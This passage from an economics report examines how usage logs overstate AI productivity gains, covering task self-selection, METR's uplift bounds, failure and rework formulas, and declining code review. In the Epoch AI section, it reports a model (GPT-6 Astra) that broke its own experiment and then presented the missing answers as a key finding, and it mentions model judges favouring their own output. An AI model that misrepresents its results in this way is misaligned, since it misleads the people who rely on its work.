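Anthropic has since moved from a single estimate to scenarios. In September 2026, it released an interactive model that lets users choose their own assumptions. According to NPR's *A new Anthropic model* (2026), the results depend on how capable AI becomes, how fast companies adopt it, whether it supports or replaces workers, and whether people who lose their jobs find new ones. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the resulting US GDP for January 2030.

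| Scenario | GDP in January 2030 | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $33.56 trillion | |
| Modest | $34.10 trillion | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | $36.34 trillion | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | $44.44 trillion | 32% higher |

Over the four years from January 2026, the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios add roughly 0.4, 2 and 7 percentage points to annual growth. The modest scenario is at the bottom of the OECD range, and the substantial one is slightly above Anthropic's 1.8. These figures are for total GDP, and output per hour could rise faster if fewer people work. In the extreme scenario, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones.

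### The example week as a whole

The same choice of assumptions arises for a single engineer. The first reading of the logs gave a time savings factor of 5 on 10 hours of a 40-hour week. Suppose the engineer also spent 10 hours a week, or 25% of the time, on this kind of work before using AI.

If the engineer's tasks have to stay in fixed proportion, the 10 hours shrink to 2 and the other 30 stay the same. The old week's work now takes 32 hours, so the speedup is 40 ÷ 32 = 1.25. If the engineer keeps spending a quarter of the week on the faster work, Anthropic's formula applies, and the speedup is 5^0.25 = 1.50. A third option is to compare the 40-hour week with the time its actual output would have taken without AI. That is 50 hours for the work done with AI plus 30 for the rest, so the speedup is (50 + 30) ÷ 40 = 2.0. The figures rise because each method gives more weight than the last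 to the extra work that the engineer does only because AI has made it faster.

After the corrections for repeated work, unrecorded reading time and the judge's overestimates, the tasks take 36 hours without AI and 12 hours with it, a speedup by a factor of 3. The remaining work takes 28 hours, so the assisted tasks take up 30% of total working time.

| Assumption | First reading of the logs | After the corrections |
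|---|---|---|
| Tasks in fixed proportion | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Constant time shares | 1.50 | 1.39 |
| This week's output at unassisted times | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The first row doesn't change because the larger share of time happens to offset the smaller factor exactly. The range narrows because the assumptions about substitution matter less when the factor is smaller.

A workforce speedup also includes the engineer's colleagues, with each person weighted by pay. If the engineer's speedup is 1.50 and the colleagues, who together earn as much as the engineer, don't use AI, the constant-share formula gives a group speedup of 1.50^0.5, or about 1.22.

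Better records could replace some of these assumptions. Cunningham notes that the elasticity can be calculated from the share of time a person spends on a task before and after AI speeds it up. The logs contain only the later share. Suppose old timesheets show that the engineer used to spend 5 hours a week on this kind of work, not 10. Its share of the week has doubled from 12.5% to 25%, and if AI makes the work 5 times faster, this implies an elasticity of about 1.5. Cunningham's formula then gives a speedup of 1.34. That is less than the 1.50 from constant shares, even though the engineer substitutes more readily, because the work that AI speeds up was a smaller part of the job before AI.

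## Correcting for which tasks people bring to AI

A time savings factor from usage logs covers only the tasks people chose to do with AI. If AI made that work five times as fast, it doesn't follow that it would have made their old work five times as fast, or that they now produce five times as much of value.

Three effects make these figures differ. The first is self-selection, in which people use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help. The second is that, within a single O*NET task, people shift towards the parts that AI does quickly. The third is that they take on work that nobody would have done without AI. The second and third effects are forms of task substitution, meaning that people spend their time on different work because that work takes less time with AI.

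### Choosing where to use AI

Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers about which tasks they give to Claude. They tended to hand over work that was easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring, and to keep high-level design for themselves. One interviewee rarely used Claude for tasks that would take under ten minutes. Expected time savings are not the only motive, since respondents to the accompanying survey of 132 staff estimated that they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves.

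Suppose a company's staff write 100 memos a week, each taking an hour by hand. They bring 30 to Claude and finish those five times as fast. The other 70 depend on things people have only said in meetings, so staff would finish them only 1.25 times as fast with Claude. If staff used Claude for all 100, the memos would take 30 × 0.2 + 70 × 0.8 = 62 hours instead of 100, a speedup of about 1.6 times. The logs contain only the first 30 memos, so an estimate based on them alone would be 5 times.

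For these memos, Anthropic's economy-wide formula would use ln 5 instead of the correct ln 1.6, so its estimate of their contribution would be more than three times the real figure. The company acknowledges that people probably bring Claude the instances where they think it will be most useful.

Self-selection also affects measures of what AI can do. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic estimated that Claude's success rate falls to 50% at a task length of 3.5 hours for API requests and, by extrapolation, about 19 hours for chats. On METR's benchmark, where researchers assign a fixed set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate falls to 50% at about 2 hours. Chat users can split a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, which may explain much of the difference. But if they also avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, its success rate in chats will be higher than it would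 be on all tasks.

Trends are hard to interpret because people may respond to a better model by bringing it harder work. The success rate and the average time savings factor could then stay flat while the model improved. Even experiments have this problem if people can choose their tasks. In a trial by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

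Self-selection distorts the estimate less in the example week, because the engineer's 30 hours without AI already count at a factor of 1 rather than 5. Task substitution distorts it more.

### Uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value

In May 2026, METR compared uplift in value with two measures based on time:

- uplift on old tasks = time without AI ÷ time with AI, for the tasks a person would do on a typical day before AI
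- uplift on new tasks = time without AI ÷ time with AI, for the tasks the person does on a typical day once AI is available
- uplift in value = value of a day's work with AI ÷ value of a day's work before AI

The new tasks include work done by hand, as long as the person chose it knowing that AI was an option. Under some simplifying assumptions, the three always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

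METR's main example is a software engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and pull requests. AI lets the engineer write pull requests twice as fast and doesn't affect documents. The engineer keeps spending four hours a day on each type of work.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4, at 1 hour each | 4, at 1 hour each |
| Pull requests | 4, at 1 hour each | 8, at 30 minutes each |

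The old tasks took 8 hours without AI and would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours with it, so uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33, or 33%. The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, or 50%.

Uplift in value is between 33% and 50%, depending on how well additional pull requests make up for missing documents. METR illustrates this with a formula in which value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. Value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, an uplift of 41%.

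The gap widens when AI greatly speeds up one task. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document still takes one hour. With the same formula for value, the engineer again splits the day equally between the two tasks and goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day to 4 of each.

| Speedup on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
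|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| 5 times | 67% | 124% | 200% |

A log-based estimate measures uplift on new tasks, the highest of the three, and only for the part of the day that the logs cover. In the first reading of the example week, the speedup of 2.0 is uplift on new tasks, and the speedup of 1.25 for tasks in fixed proportion is uplift on old tasks.

### Why the order holds, and when it fails

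The lower limit follows from what the engineer could have done with AI but chose not to. In the example with 33% and 50%, AI cuts the work that used to fill an eight-hour day to six hours, so the engineer could use the other two hours to produce a third more documents and a third more pull requests. If the engineer prefers another mix, that mix must be worth at least as much, so the value of the day's work has risen by at least a third.

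The same reasoning, applied to the time before AI, gives the upper limit. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours by hand, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in eight hours. The engineer chose to do four documents and four pull requests instead, so those must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new day's work. The value of a day's work has therefore risen by at most half.

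Statisticians face this problem when they measure inflation. Shoppers buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap, so the measured change in prices depends on whether the statistician prices the basket of goods people used to buy (a Laspeyres index) or the one they buy now (a Paasche index). In METR's example, hours replace prices. The time needed for the old basket of tasks falls by 25%, from 8 hours to 6, and the time needed for the new basket falls by 33%, from 12 hours to 8. The economist A. A. Konüs showed in 1924 that the true change in the cost of living lies between two such indices. In this example, the true change is a 29% fall, which corresponds to the 41% uplift in value.

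Cunningham and Whitfill set out the assumptions in a formal companion note: people divide a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value from it, AI makes no task slower, and doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

That last assumption is doubtful for a researcher who has a limited number of good ideas to test. Without it, the limits still hold if uplift in value is defined as a ratio of times, but they apply to two different ratios. Uplift on old tasks is a lower limit on the time ratio for reaching the old level of value, and uplift on new tasks is an upper limit on the time ratio for reaching the new level. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about value. Cunningham and Whitfill acknowledged simplifying but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader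 assumptions.

The order can reverse if people misjudge where AI helps. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents, and so spends seven hours on documents and one on pull requests. The engineer then produces 7 documents and 2 pull requests, which would take nine hours by hand. Uplift on new tasks is only 9 ÷ 8 = 1.13, below the 1.33 for old tasks. By METR's formula, value falls from 4 before AI to √(7 × 2) = 3.74, so the engineer is worse off.

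METR gives other reasons people might not divide their time as the theory requires. They may use AI on a task today to learn how to use it better later, and employers find it hard to give staff the right incentives. There is also no standard way to divide work into tasks, which matters a great deal for the dispute over Anthropic's estimate.

### METR's objection to the 17% figure

Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year amounts to a total productivity gain of roughly 17%. It weights each O*NET task by the time people spent on it before AI, so METR's theory would suggest that the figure is too low. METR nevertheless thinks it is probably too high, because each O*NET task is a group of different tasks. Anthropic measured a fivefold speedup on the particular requests people brought to Claude and applied it to the whole group.

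METR's examples are requests to translate a paragraph into French and to write a memo from source material. Claude may well make both tasks five times as fast, and people may still spend about the same share of their time on translation and memos as before. But Claude probably would not have made all their earlier translations and memos five times as fast.

Suppose an employee at an export company spends five hours a week translating contracts, which need so much care that Claude saves no time. With Claude, the employee also spends half an hour a week translating foreign newsletters, which would take two and a half hours by hand. Total time spent on translation has hardly changed, and the company has gained only translations of some newsletters that it hadn't thought worth translating before. But the logs contain only the newsletters, which Claude makes five times as fast to translate, so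 Anthropic's formula would count all five of the original hours as five times as productive, even though the contracts take as long as before.

If people shift far enough within O*NET tasks, the logs could show an arbitrarily large speedup even though the gain in value is arbitrarily small. METR hasn't measured how far people shift, so we can't use this objection to work out the right figure. Anthropic's staff survey offers a little evidence. For almost every type of coding task, staff reported spending somewhat less time on it with Claude but producing considerably more. We would expect this if people were doing more within each category, but it doesn't show whether the additional debugging, for example, was as useful as the old debugging.

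Windfall Trust finds METR's examples unconvincing. It argues that O*NET tasks are already fine-grained and that chatbots can do translation and writing from start to finish, so there may be little reason to divide the tasks further. But the O*NET entries support METR's view. The entry for translators covers legal documents, scientific works and news reports, and the entry that covers memos also covers invoices, letters and financial statements. Claude could easily save much more time on some of these than on others.

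The 17% could also be too low, because weights from before AI leave out the benefit of moving time towards tasks that AI speeds up. Cunningham compares this to an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Somebody who spent almost nothing on gold before would appear to gain almost nothing. If they then spent 1% of their income on things made of gold, which would have cost their whole income at the old price, they would appear to be twice as rich. The real gain is in between, and depends on how much better gold is than the steel or bronze they used before.

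Anthropic's formula allows for some of this shift by assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1. It is too low only if people substitute between tasks more readily than that. A company working from its own logs has the opposite problem, because logs record how people divide their time after AI. The next table returns to the case where AI makes a tenth of somebody's work five times as fast, and adds Cunningham's figures for a tenth measured after AI:

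| Elasticity | Gain if it was a tenth of their time before AI | Gain if it is a tenth of their time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

If the elasticity is 2, people have moved a lot of time into the faster work, so a task that now takes up 10% of their time took up about 2% before. An analyst who mistook the 10% for the earlier share would report a gain of 40% instead of 8.7%.

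### How much of the work is new

In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened otherwise. Their examples included larger versions of existing projects, interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, and exploratory work that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were the most capable models available at the time, and the share may have grown since, as agents now take less effort to direct.

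Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* defines new work strictly, as work that no one would have done if Claude hadn't. A report that a colleague would have written instead doesn't qualify. Respondents chose from five bands, the lowest being 0–20%. If the 27% is an average of the bands' midpoints, someone who does no new work still counts as 10%. The answers weren't anonymous, and people who were enthusiastic about Claude may have been more likely to respond.

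The 27% is a share of work, but the question's wording leaves unclear how to measure it. If staff were thinking of the time they spend with Claude, new work could make up a much larger share of the time the same tasks would take without AI. Suppose AI makes the new work ten times as fast and the rest three times as fast. In 100 hours with Claude, the 27 hours of new work would take 270 hours without AI, and the other 73 hours of work would take 219. New work would then be 55% of the unassisted total.

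METR has one direct measurement of how much estimated unassisted time comes from work people wouldn't have done without AI. When Amy Deng checked the judge in the transcript study, one staff member labelled eight pull requests and said 3.5 of them were such work. These made up about 47% of the estimated unassisted time. Eight pull requests by one person can't establish a typical rate, but they show that new work can account for nearly half of an estimate even after the judge has removed failed and abandoned requests.

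### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if somebody does it only because AI has made it quicker. Such a task adds much less value than the time saving suggests. The name comes from Cunningham's comparison with a car dealer who starts selling Cadillacs at the price of a Toyota. Toyota buyers who switch are better off, but by less than the old difference in price, since they weren't willing to pay it.

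Cunningham gives the example of spending five minutes a day having ChatGPT do literature reviews that would take him eight hours by hand. This speedup of about 100 times makes him appear to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he would not have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews without ChatGPT. Kwa describes similar work at METR, such as building a visualiser for the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

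Cunningham and Whitfill explain the effect with the demand curve for a task, plotted against the time it takes. The value AI adds is the area under the curve between the old time and the new time. One of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in a single attempt. Suppose an app takes 40 hours by hand and one hour with AI, and someone builds ten a year with AI but would have built none if each had taken more than three hours.

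| Measure | Calculation | Hours gained a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on old tasks | (40 − 1) × 0 apps | 0 |
| Value of the apps, minus the time spent on them | (3 − 1) × 10 apps | 20 |
| Time saved on new tasks | (40 − 1) × 10 apps | 390 |

A log-based estimate would give the 390 hours as time saved. The error has no upper limit. If the apps each took 400 hours to build by hand, the estimate would rise to 3,990 hours, even though the apps would be no more useful.

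Such work still has some value. Kwa argues that if researchers choose to spend an hour on a Cadillac task, that hour must be worth at least as much to them as an hour of writing core code by hand. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on this kind of code, so code that would take an hour to write without AI is worth at least 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04 hours of core coding. This assumes that researchers choose sensibly. Kwa suspects that they sometimes don't, partly because coding with AI is fun.

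Some new work is probably worth far more than this minimum. If nobody did a task before, that shows only that it wasn't worth its full unassisted time or that nobody available had the skills. Anthropic classified 8.6% of its staff's Claude Code tasks as fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that teams usually leave alone, and suggests that the fixes could add up to larger gains in efficiency. The team that trains Claude's underlying models used Claude Code largely to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. One of those experiments could be more valuable than anything the team would have done by hand.

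### The example week without the new work

Suppose 25 of the 50 unassisted hours in the example week were for work that nobody would have done without AI. If that work is worth nothing, the week's output is worth 25 + 30 = 55 hours of unassisted work, and the speedup falls from 2.0 to 55 ÷ 40 = 1.38.

At a factor of 5, the engineer spent 5 hours on the new work. If that work was worth at least 5 hours, the speedup is at least (25 + 5 + 30) ÷ 40 = 1.5. The next table repeats the calculation with the earlier corrections. The AI-assisted work now takes 12 hours instead of the 36 it would take without AI, and other work takes 28 hours. Half of the AI-assisted work is again new.

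| Value of the new work | First reading of the logs | After the earlier corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Its full unassisted time | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| The time the engineer spent on it | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Nothing | 1.38 | 1.15 |

The bottom row is pessimistic because it implies that the engineer wastes 5 or 6 hours every week. The top row would be right only if the engineer had been almost willing to do all the new work by hand.

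### Ways to correct the estimate

The simplest way to correct for self-selection is to sample tasks before anyone decides whether to use AI. A company could draw 100 tasks at random from its list of planned work, then record how people did each one and how long it took. The sample would include the tasks people do without AI, which the logs leave out.

This doesn't fully remove task substitution, because people who have AI also plan different work. A list from before the company adopted AI would be better, and would give an estimate of uplift on old tasks. Combining that with an estimate of uplift on new tasks for the whole working week would put limits on the uplift in value. METR is also considering experiments that give every participant the same fixed tasks, which prevents people from choosing their tasks but requires the researchers to pick ones that represent real work.

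Another option is to ask people, soon after they finish a task, whether anyone would have done it without AI. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a dashboard that was nearly worth building by hand from one that was hardly worth five minutes. Asking for the longest time they would have spent on the task without AI would be more informative. If a dashboard would take ten hours to build by hand and its author would have spent at most two, the estimate should count two hours.

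People may not know the answer, so Cunningham suggests observing what they do when AI becomes slightly less convenient. Researchers could require a minute of solving CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to block bots) for each request, or study what happens when the model responds slowly. If someone drops a task because of one extra minute, the task was worth barely more than the time it already took.

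Researchers can also survey people about value directly. In one question, METR asks how many months a person would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, it asks how many copies of that person, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may have a more grounded view than the people doing the work. The wording still matters. METR designed two of its questions to produce roughly equivalent answers, but found a meaningful discrepancy between them.

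Kwa's alternative is to start from the amount people produce, in this case the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor at Anthropic. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. With an elasticity of 1 and no speedup outside coding, researchers would be 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as productive. Unlike estimates based on the coding speedup, this one barely depends on the elasticity:

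| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researchers' productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If more code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers will move their time out of coding, and only a huge speedup could still produce eight times as much code. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The amount of code therefore reflects how useful researchers find it, if they divide their time sensibly and a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa thinks neither condition fully holds and lowers the central estimate to about 2.5. A rough figure from METR's 2025 trial is that AI-written code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job. If that is right,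 a version of the model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code gives only 1.84 to 2.08.

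## Allowing for errors, checking and rework

A time savings factor compares two ways of producing the same output, so it is misleading if the AI-assisted output is worse. Suppose an analyst asks Claude for a sales forecast, pastes it into a presentation and closes the chat after ten minutes. The judge estimates that a professional would have needed four hours. But the forecast counts one region twice. The analyst may notice and spend an hour fixing it, a colleague may order too much stock because of it, or nobody may ever use it. The log and the estimated saving are the same in each case. The effect on colleagues is especially hard to trace, because the person who finds the mistake may not know that AI was involved.

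### Adding checks and failures to the formula

If the missing quantities were known, the correction would be simple:

expected assisted time = time with AI + checking time + (chance of failure × time to redo the task by hand)

A task might take 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it. The user spends another half hour checking the result, and 30% of the time the result is unusable and the user has to do the task by hand. The expected assisted time is 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 3 hours, so the time savings factor is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. If the log covers only the first hour, the estimated factor will be 5.

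| Chance of failure | Expected assisted time | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 hours | 3.3 |
| 10% | 2 hours | 2.5 |
| 30% | 3 hours | 1.7 |
| 50% | 4 hours | 1.25 |
| 70% | 5 hours | 1 |

Failures limit the factor however fast the AI is. Even if the AI took no time and its work needed no checking, a 30% failure rate would add an average of 1.5 hours per task, so the factor could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3. An average factor of 10 or 20 is therefore believable only if failures are rare or quick to repair.

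Bad results can often be fixed quickly. If the user can fix one in an hour instead of starting again, the expected time in the example falls to 1.8 hours and the factor rises to 2.8. The user could also ask the AI to try once more before doing the task by hand. If the second attempt takes as long as the first and has the same 30% chance of failure, the factor is 2.1. But whatever caused the first failure may well cause another. If the second attempt has a 60% chance of failure, the factor is only 1.75, hardly better than without a retry.

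The formula also assumes that the user catches every failure. Suppose the user skips the check, and each bad result reaches a colleague who spends 4 hours finding the cause and 5 hours redoing the work. The expected time is then 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7 hours, and the factor is 1.35. The half-hour check was worth doing, but the user who skips it appears more productive because the colleague spends the extra hours.

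### How judges decide that a task succeeded

Researchers need a failure rate to use the formula. A log contains the user's reaction to the output, which is weak evidence of whether the output was right. For example, METR's judge for coding transcripts treats a move to the next topic as approval. This is reasonable because people who get broken code often complain, but a user may also change the subject because they have given up, plan to fix the code themselves, or haven't run it yet. A user may also thank Claude for legal advice that a lawyer would reject.

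For the January 2026 Economic Index report, Appel and colleagues had Claude read each conversation and judge whether Claude had completed the task successfully.

| Sample | Tasks Claude judged successful |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 67% |
| Claude.ai, everyday personal tasks | 78% |
| Claude.ai, software development | 61% |
| API records | 49% |

The API rate may be lower because the user has no chance to correct Claude within a single record, or because a record from the middle of a longer exchange can look like a failure.

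The researchers checked the judge against a human's ratings on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts from users who had given feedback. They used internal and synthetic data for the API. Neither set is representative of real use. The judge's ratings matched the human's more closely when it was asked a simple question about success than when it was asked a detailed one. These checks don't show whether the work held up after the conversation ended, because the human rater saw only the same transcript as the judge.

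Having a model judge its own work is also a problem. If Claude gives a wrong answer because it has learned a false legal rule, it will probably accept that answer when judging it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a related weakness in newer models, which preferred their own output to better work by people. A judge with this bias would overestimate the success rate.

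The failure rate depends on users as well as the model. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses, although they also attempted higher-value tasks. A company with many new users could therefore have a higher failure rate than Anthropic's average, even with the same model.

A company could get better evidence by drawing 50 logged tasks at random and asking someone other than the user to check the results. Asking again a month later would show whether anyone still uses the output and how long people have spent repairing it. This is more work than running an LLM judge, but a modest sample would distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 40% one.

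### What failures do to the 1.8% estimate

Anthropic's estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth does not account for failed tasks. To correct this, Appel and colleagues multiplied each task's saving, measured in logarithms, by Claude's success rate on that task.

| | Claude.ai chats | API records |
|---|---|---|
| Before allowing for failures | 1.8 | 1.8 |
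| After allowing for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| After allowing for failures, with tasks that substitute poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The figures are percentage points a year. The chapter's summary gives only the 1.0, which comes from the API data. The 1.2 matches the result of multiplying 1.8 by the average success rate of 0.67. The same calculation for the API gives 0.9 rather than 1.0, so Claude probably did somewhat better than average on the API tasks that count most towards the total.

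This correction is milder than the rework formula because it counts a failed task as saving no time, as if the user had done it by hand from the start. Appel and colleagues justify this by assuming that each task has smaller parts and that people use AI only for the parts where it works. But the success rates come from requests that people sent to Claude, so when one failed, the user had already spent time writing the request and reading the answer.

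As a simplified example, suppose AI makes every task five times as fast, but a third of attempts fail and users redo all of those by hand. Work that would take an hour without AI then takes 0.2 + 0.33 = 0.53 hours on average, a speedup of 1.9 times rather than five.

| Treatment of failures | Effective factor | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 5 | 1.8 |
| Saving multiplied by the success rate | 2.9 | 1.2 |
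| Every failure redone by hand | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| The same, plus six minutes of checking per unassisted hour | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The bottom two rows are probably too pessimistic, because people can often salvage part of a failed answer, and they abandon some tasks that weren't worth doing by hand. Both rows are also based on success rates from November 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Still, choosing between two reasonable ways of counting failures changes the result about as much as choosing whether to count them at all.

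### Work that falls short of a professional standard

The labels "success" and "failure" are too crude for a report that is mostly right. Epoch AI has tested how much of its own work AI can do to the standard it expects of employees (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

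*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. The paper still counts this as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected all of that work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Somebody would have to find and fix each mistake.

The 65% measures how much of the standard the output met, so it can't be used as the chance of success in the rework formula. The missing requirements may also be the hard ones. Suppose a report takes 10 hours by hand, and with AI the researcher spends 1 hour giving instructions and 2 hours looking for mistakes. If fixing the missing 35% of the requirements takes 35% of the original time, the total is 6.5 hours and the factor is 1.5. If fixing them takes 6 hours, because the model did the easy parts and left the difficult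 ones, the total is 9 hours and the factor is 1.1.

One of the failures would be very hard to spot in a log. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An LLM judge reading the transcript would see a completed experiment with an interesting result, and might estimate that the work would have taken several days without AI. But the researcher would have to notice the faulty limit and rerun the experiment.

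Hong repeated the test in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none reached the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so benchmark scores are a poor substitute for checking the work itself.

AI may still save Epoch AI time despite these results. The models worked alone, whereas the people in usage logs can correct a model as it works. The test also leans towards tasks that models fail. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. For tasks like basic charting, checking takes little time and the original factor may be nearly right.

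### When the output of code doubles

The most detailed evidence on quality at a workplace comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

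AI may not have caused all of that rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for general trends by looking at colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, had raised developers' output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everybody at once, so it could have come from better models or something unrelated. The company also gave staff unlimited AI budgets, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

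Coarse measures showed no decline in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

By April 2026, pull requests per developer had risen by a factor of 1.8 and reverts by a factor of 1.4. A developer who used to make 20 pull requests a month, one of them a revert, would now make 36, of which an average of 1.4 would be reverts. Reverts would fall from 5% to 3.9% of pull requests, but their number would rise by 40%. The falling share suggests that the average change is no worse, but the time people lose to repairs depends on the total number of reverts.

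A count of reverts also leaves out defects that nobody has noticed yet, and people were looking less carefully. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

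Such a company could find that its reviewers spend no more time on review than before and conclude that AI-written code makes no extra work for colleagues. Suppose a team used to merge 100 pull requests a month and spent 15 minutes reviewing each, or 25 hours in total. If it now merges 200 and spends seven and a half minutes on each, the total is still 25 hours, but each change gets half the review time. Any errors the reviewers miss will take up time later, and neither the coding log nor the reviewers' timesheets will record the reason.

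Code is getting less review elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. These figures probably understate the difference between the two groups, because the changes with no sign of AI use must include some undetected AI-written code. Fewer comments could also mean that the code needs fewer corrections.

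The studies that He and colleagues review have mixed results on the longer-term effects. Some found that AI-generated code was more complex, or that developers rewrote it more often. A controlled experiment found no penalty when other developers later maintained code written with AI.

### When AI improves the work

People also make mistakes without AI, so the rework formula understates the time AI saves if it counts only the AI's failures. Suppose the 5-hour task also needs half an hour of checking when a person does it without AI, and the person has to start again 10% of the time. The expected unassisted time is then 5 + 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 6 hours. If the AI-assisted time is still 3 hours, the factor is 2 instead of 1.7. If the AI's failure rate fell to 5%, half the person's, the assisted time would be 1.75 hours and the factor would be 3.4.

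A time estimate can badly undervalue AI when its main contribution is to find errors. Suppose an engineer spends ten minutes having an agent review a script that moves customer records to a new database. The judge estimates that the review would have taken two hours by hand, so it credits the agent with saving just under two hours. But the agent found a mistake that would have taken the team 40 hours to repair. If nobody would have reviewed the script by hand, the correction for new work would reduce the credit further, perhaps to almost nothing, even though the review was AI's most valuable work that week.

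The AI reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied may provide some of this benefit, since they now read many changes that no person reads. Researchers have only begun to evaluate how well such tools work, so it is not yet safe to assume either that automated review makes up for the loss of human review or that it doesn't.

### The example week with checking and repair

The calculations for the example week have so far treated most of the hours outside the logs as ordinary work that AI doesn't affect. Suppose 5 of those 30 hours were spent checking and repairing AI output. Those 5 hours count as time spent on the AI-assisted tasks, so the time savings factor in the first reading of the logs falls from 50 ÷ 10 = 5 to 50 ÷ 15 ≈ 3.3.

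The speedup for the whole week also falls. If the new work is worth nothing, the week's output would have taken 25 + 25 = 50 hours without AI, so the speedup is 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, down from 1.38. The next table gives the other cases, assuming that half of the checking and repair was for new work and that the 5 hours are in addition to the 2 hours of reading that an earlier correction already moved.

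| Value of the new work | First reading of the logs | First reading, with checking and repair | After the earlier corrections | After the earlier corrections, with checking and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its full unassisted time | 2.0 | 1.88 | 1.6 | 1.48 |
| The time the engineer spent on it | 1.5 | 1.44 | 1.3 | 1.24 |
| Nothing | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

In the least favourable case, the engineer gets only 3% more done in the week, even though AI still cuts the time for the logged tasks by about half, from 36 hours to 17.

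## Going from hours saved to research progress

If an AI company's engineers get 25% more done in a week, its research won't necessarily go 25% faster. The engineers write the code for an experiment, but the company also has to run the experiment on its chips, interpret the result and decide what to try next. AI may speed up those steps much less.

### Where research has to wait

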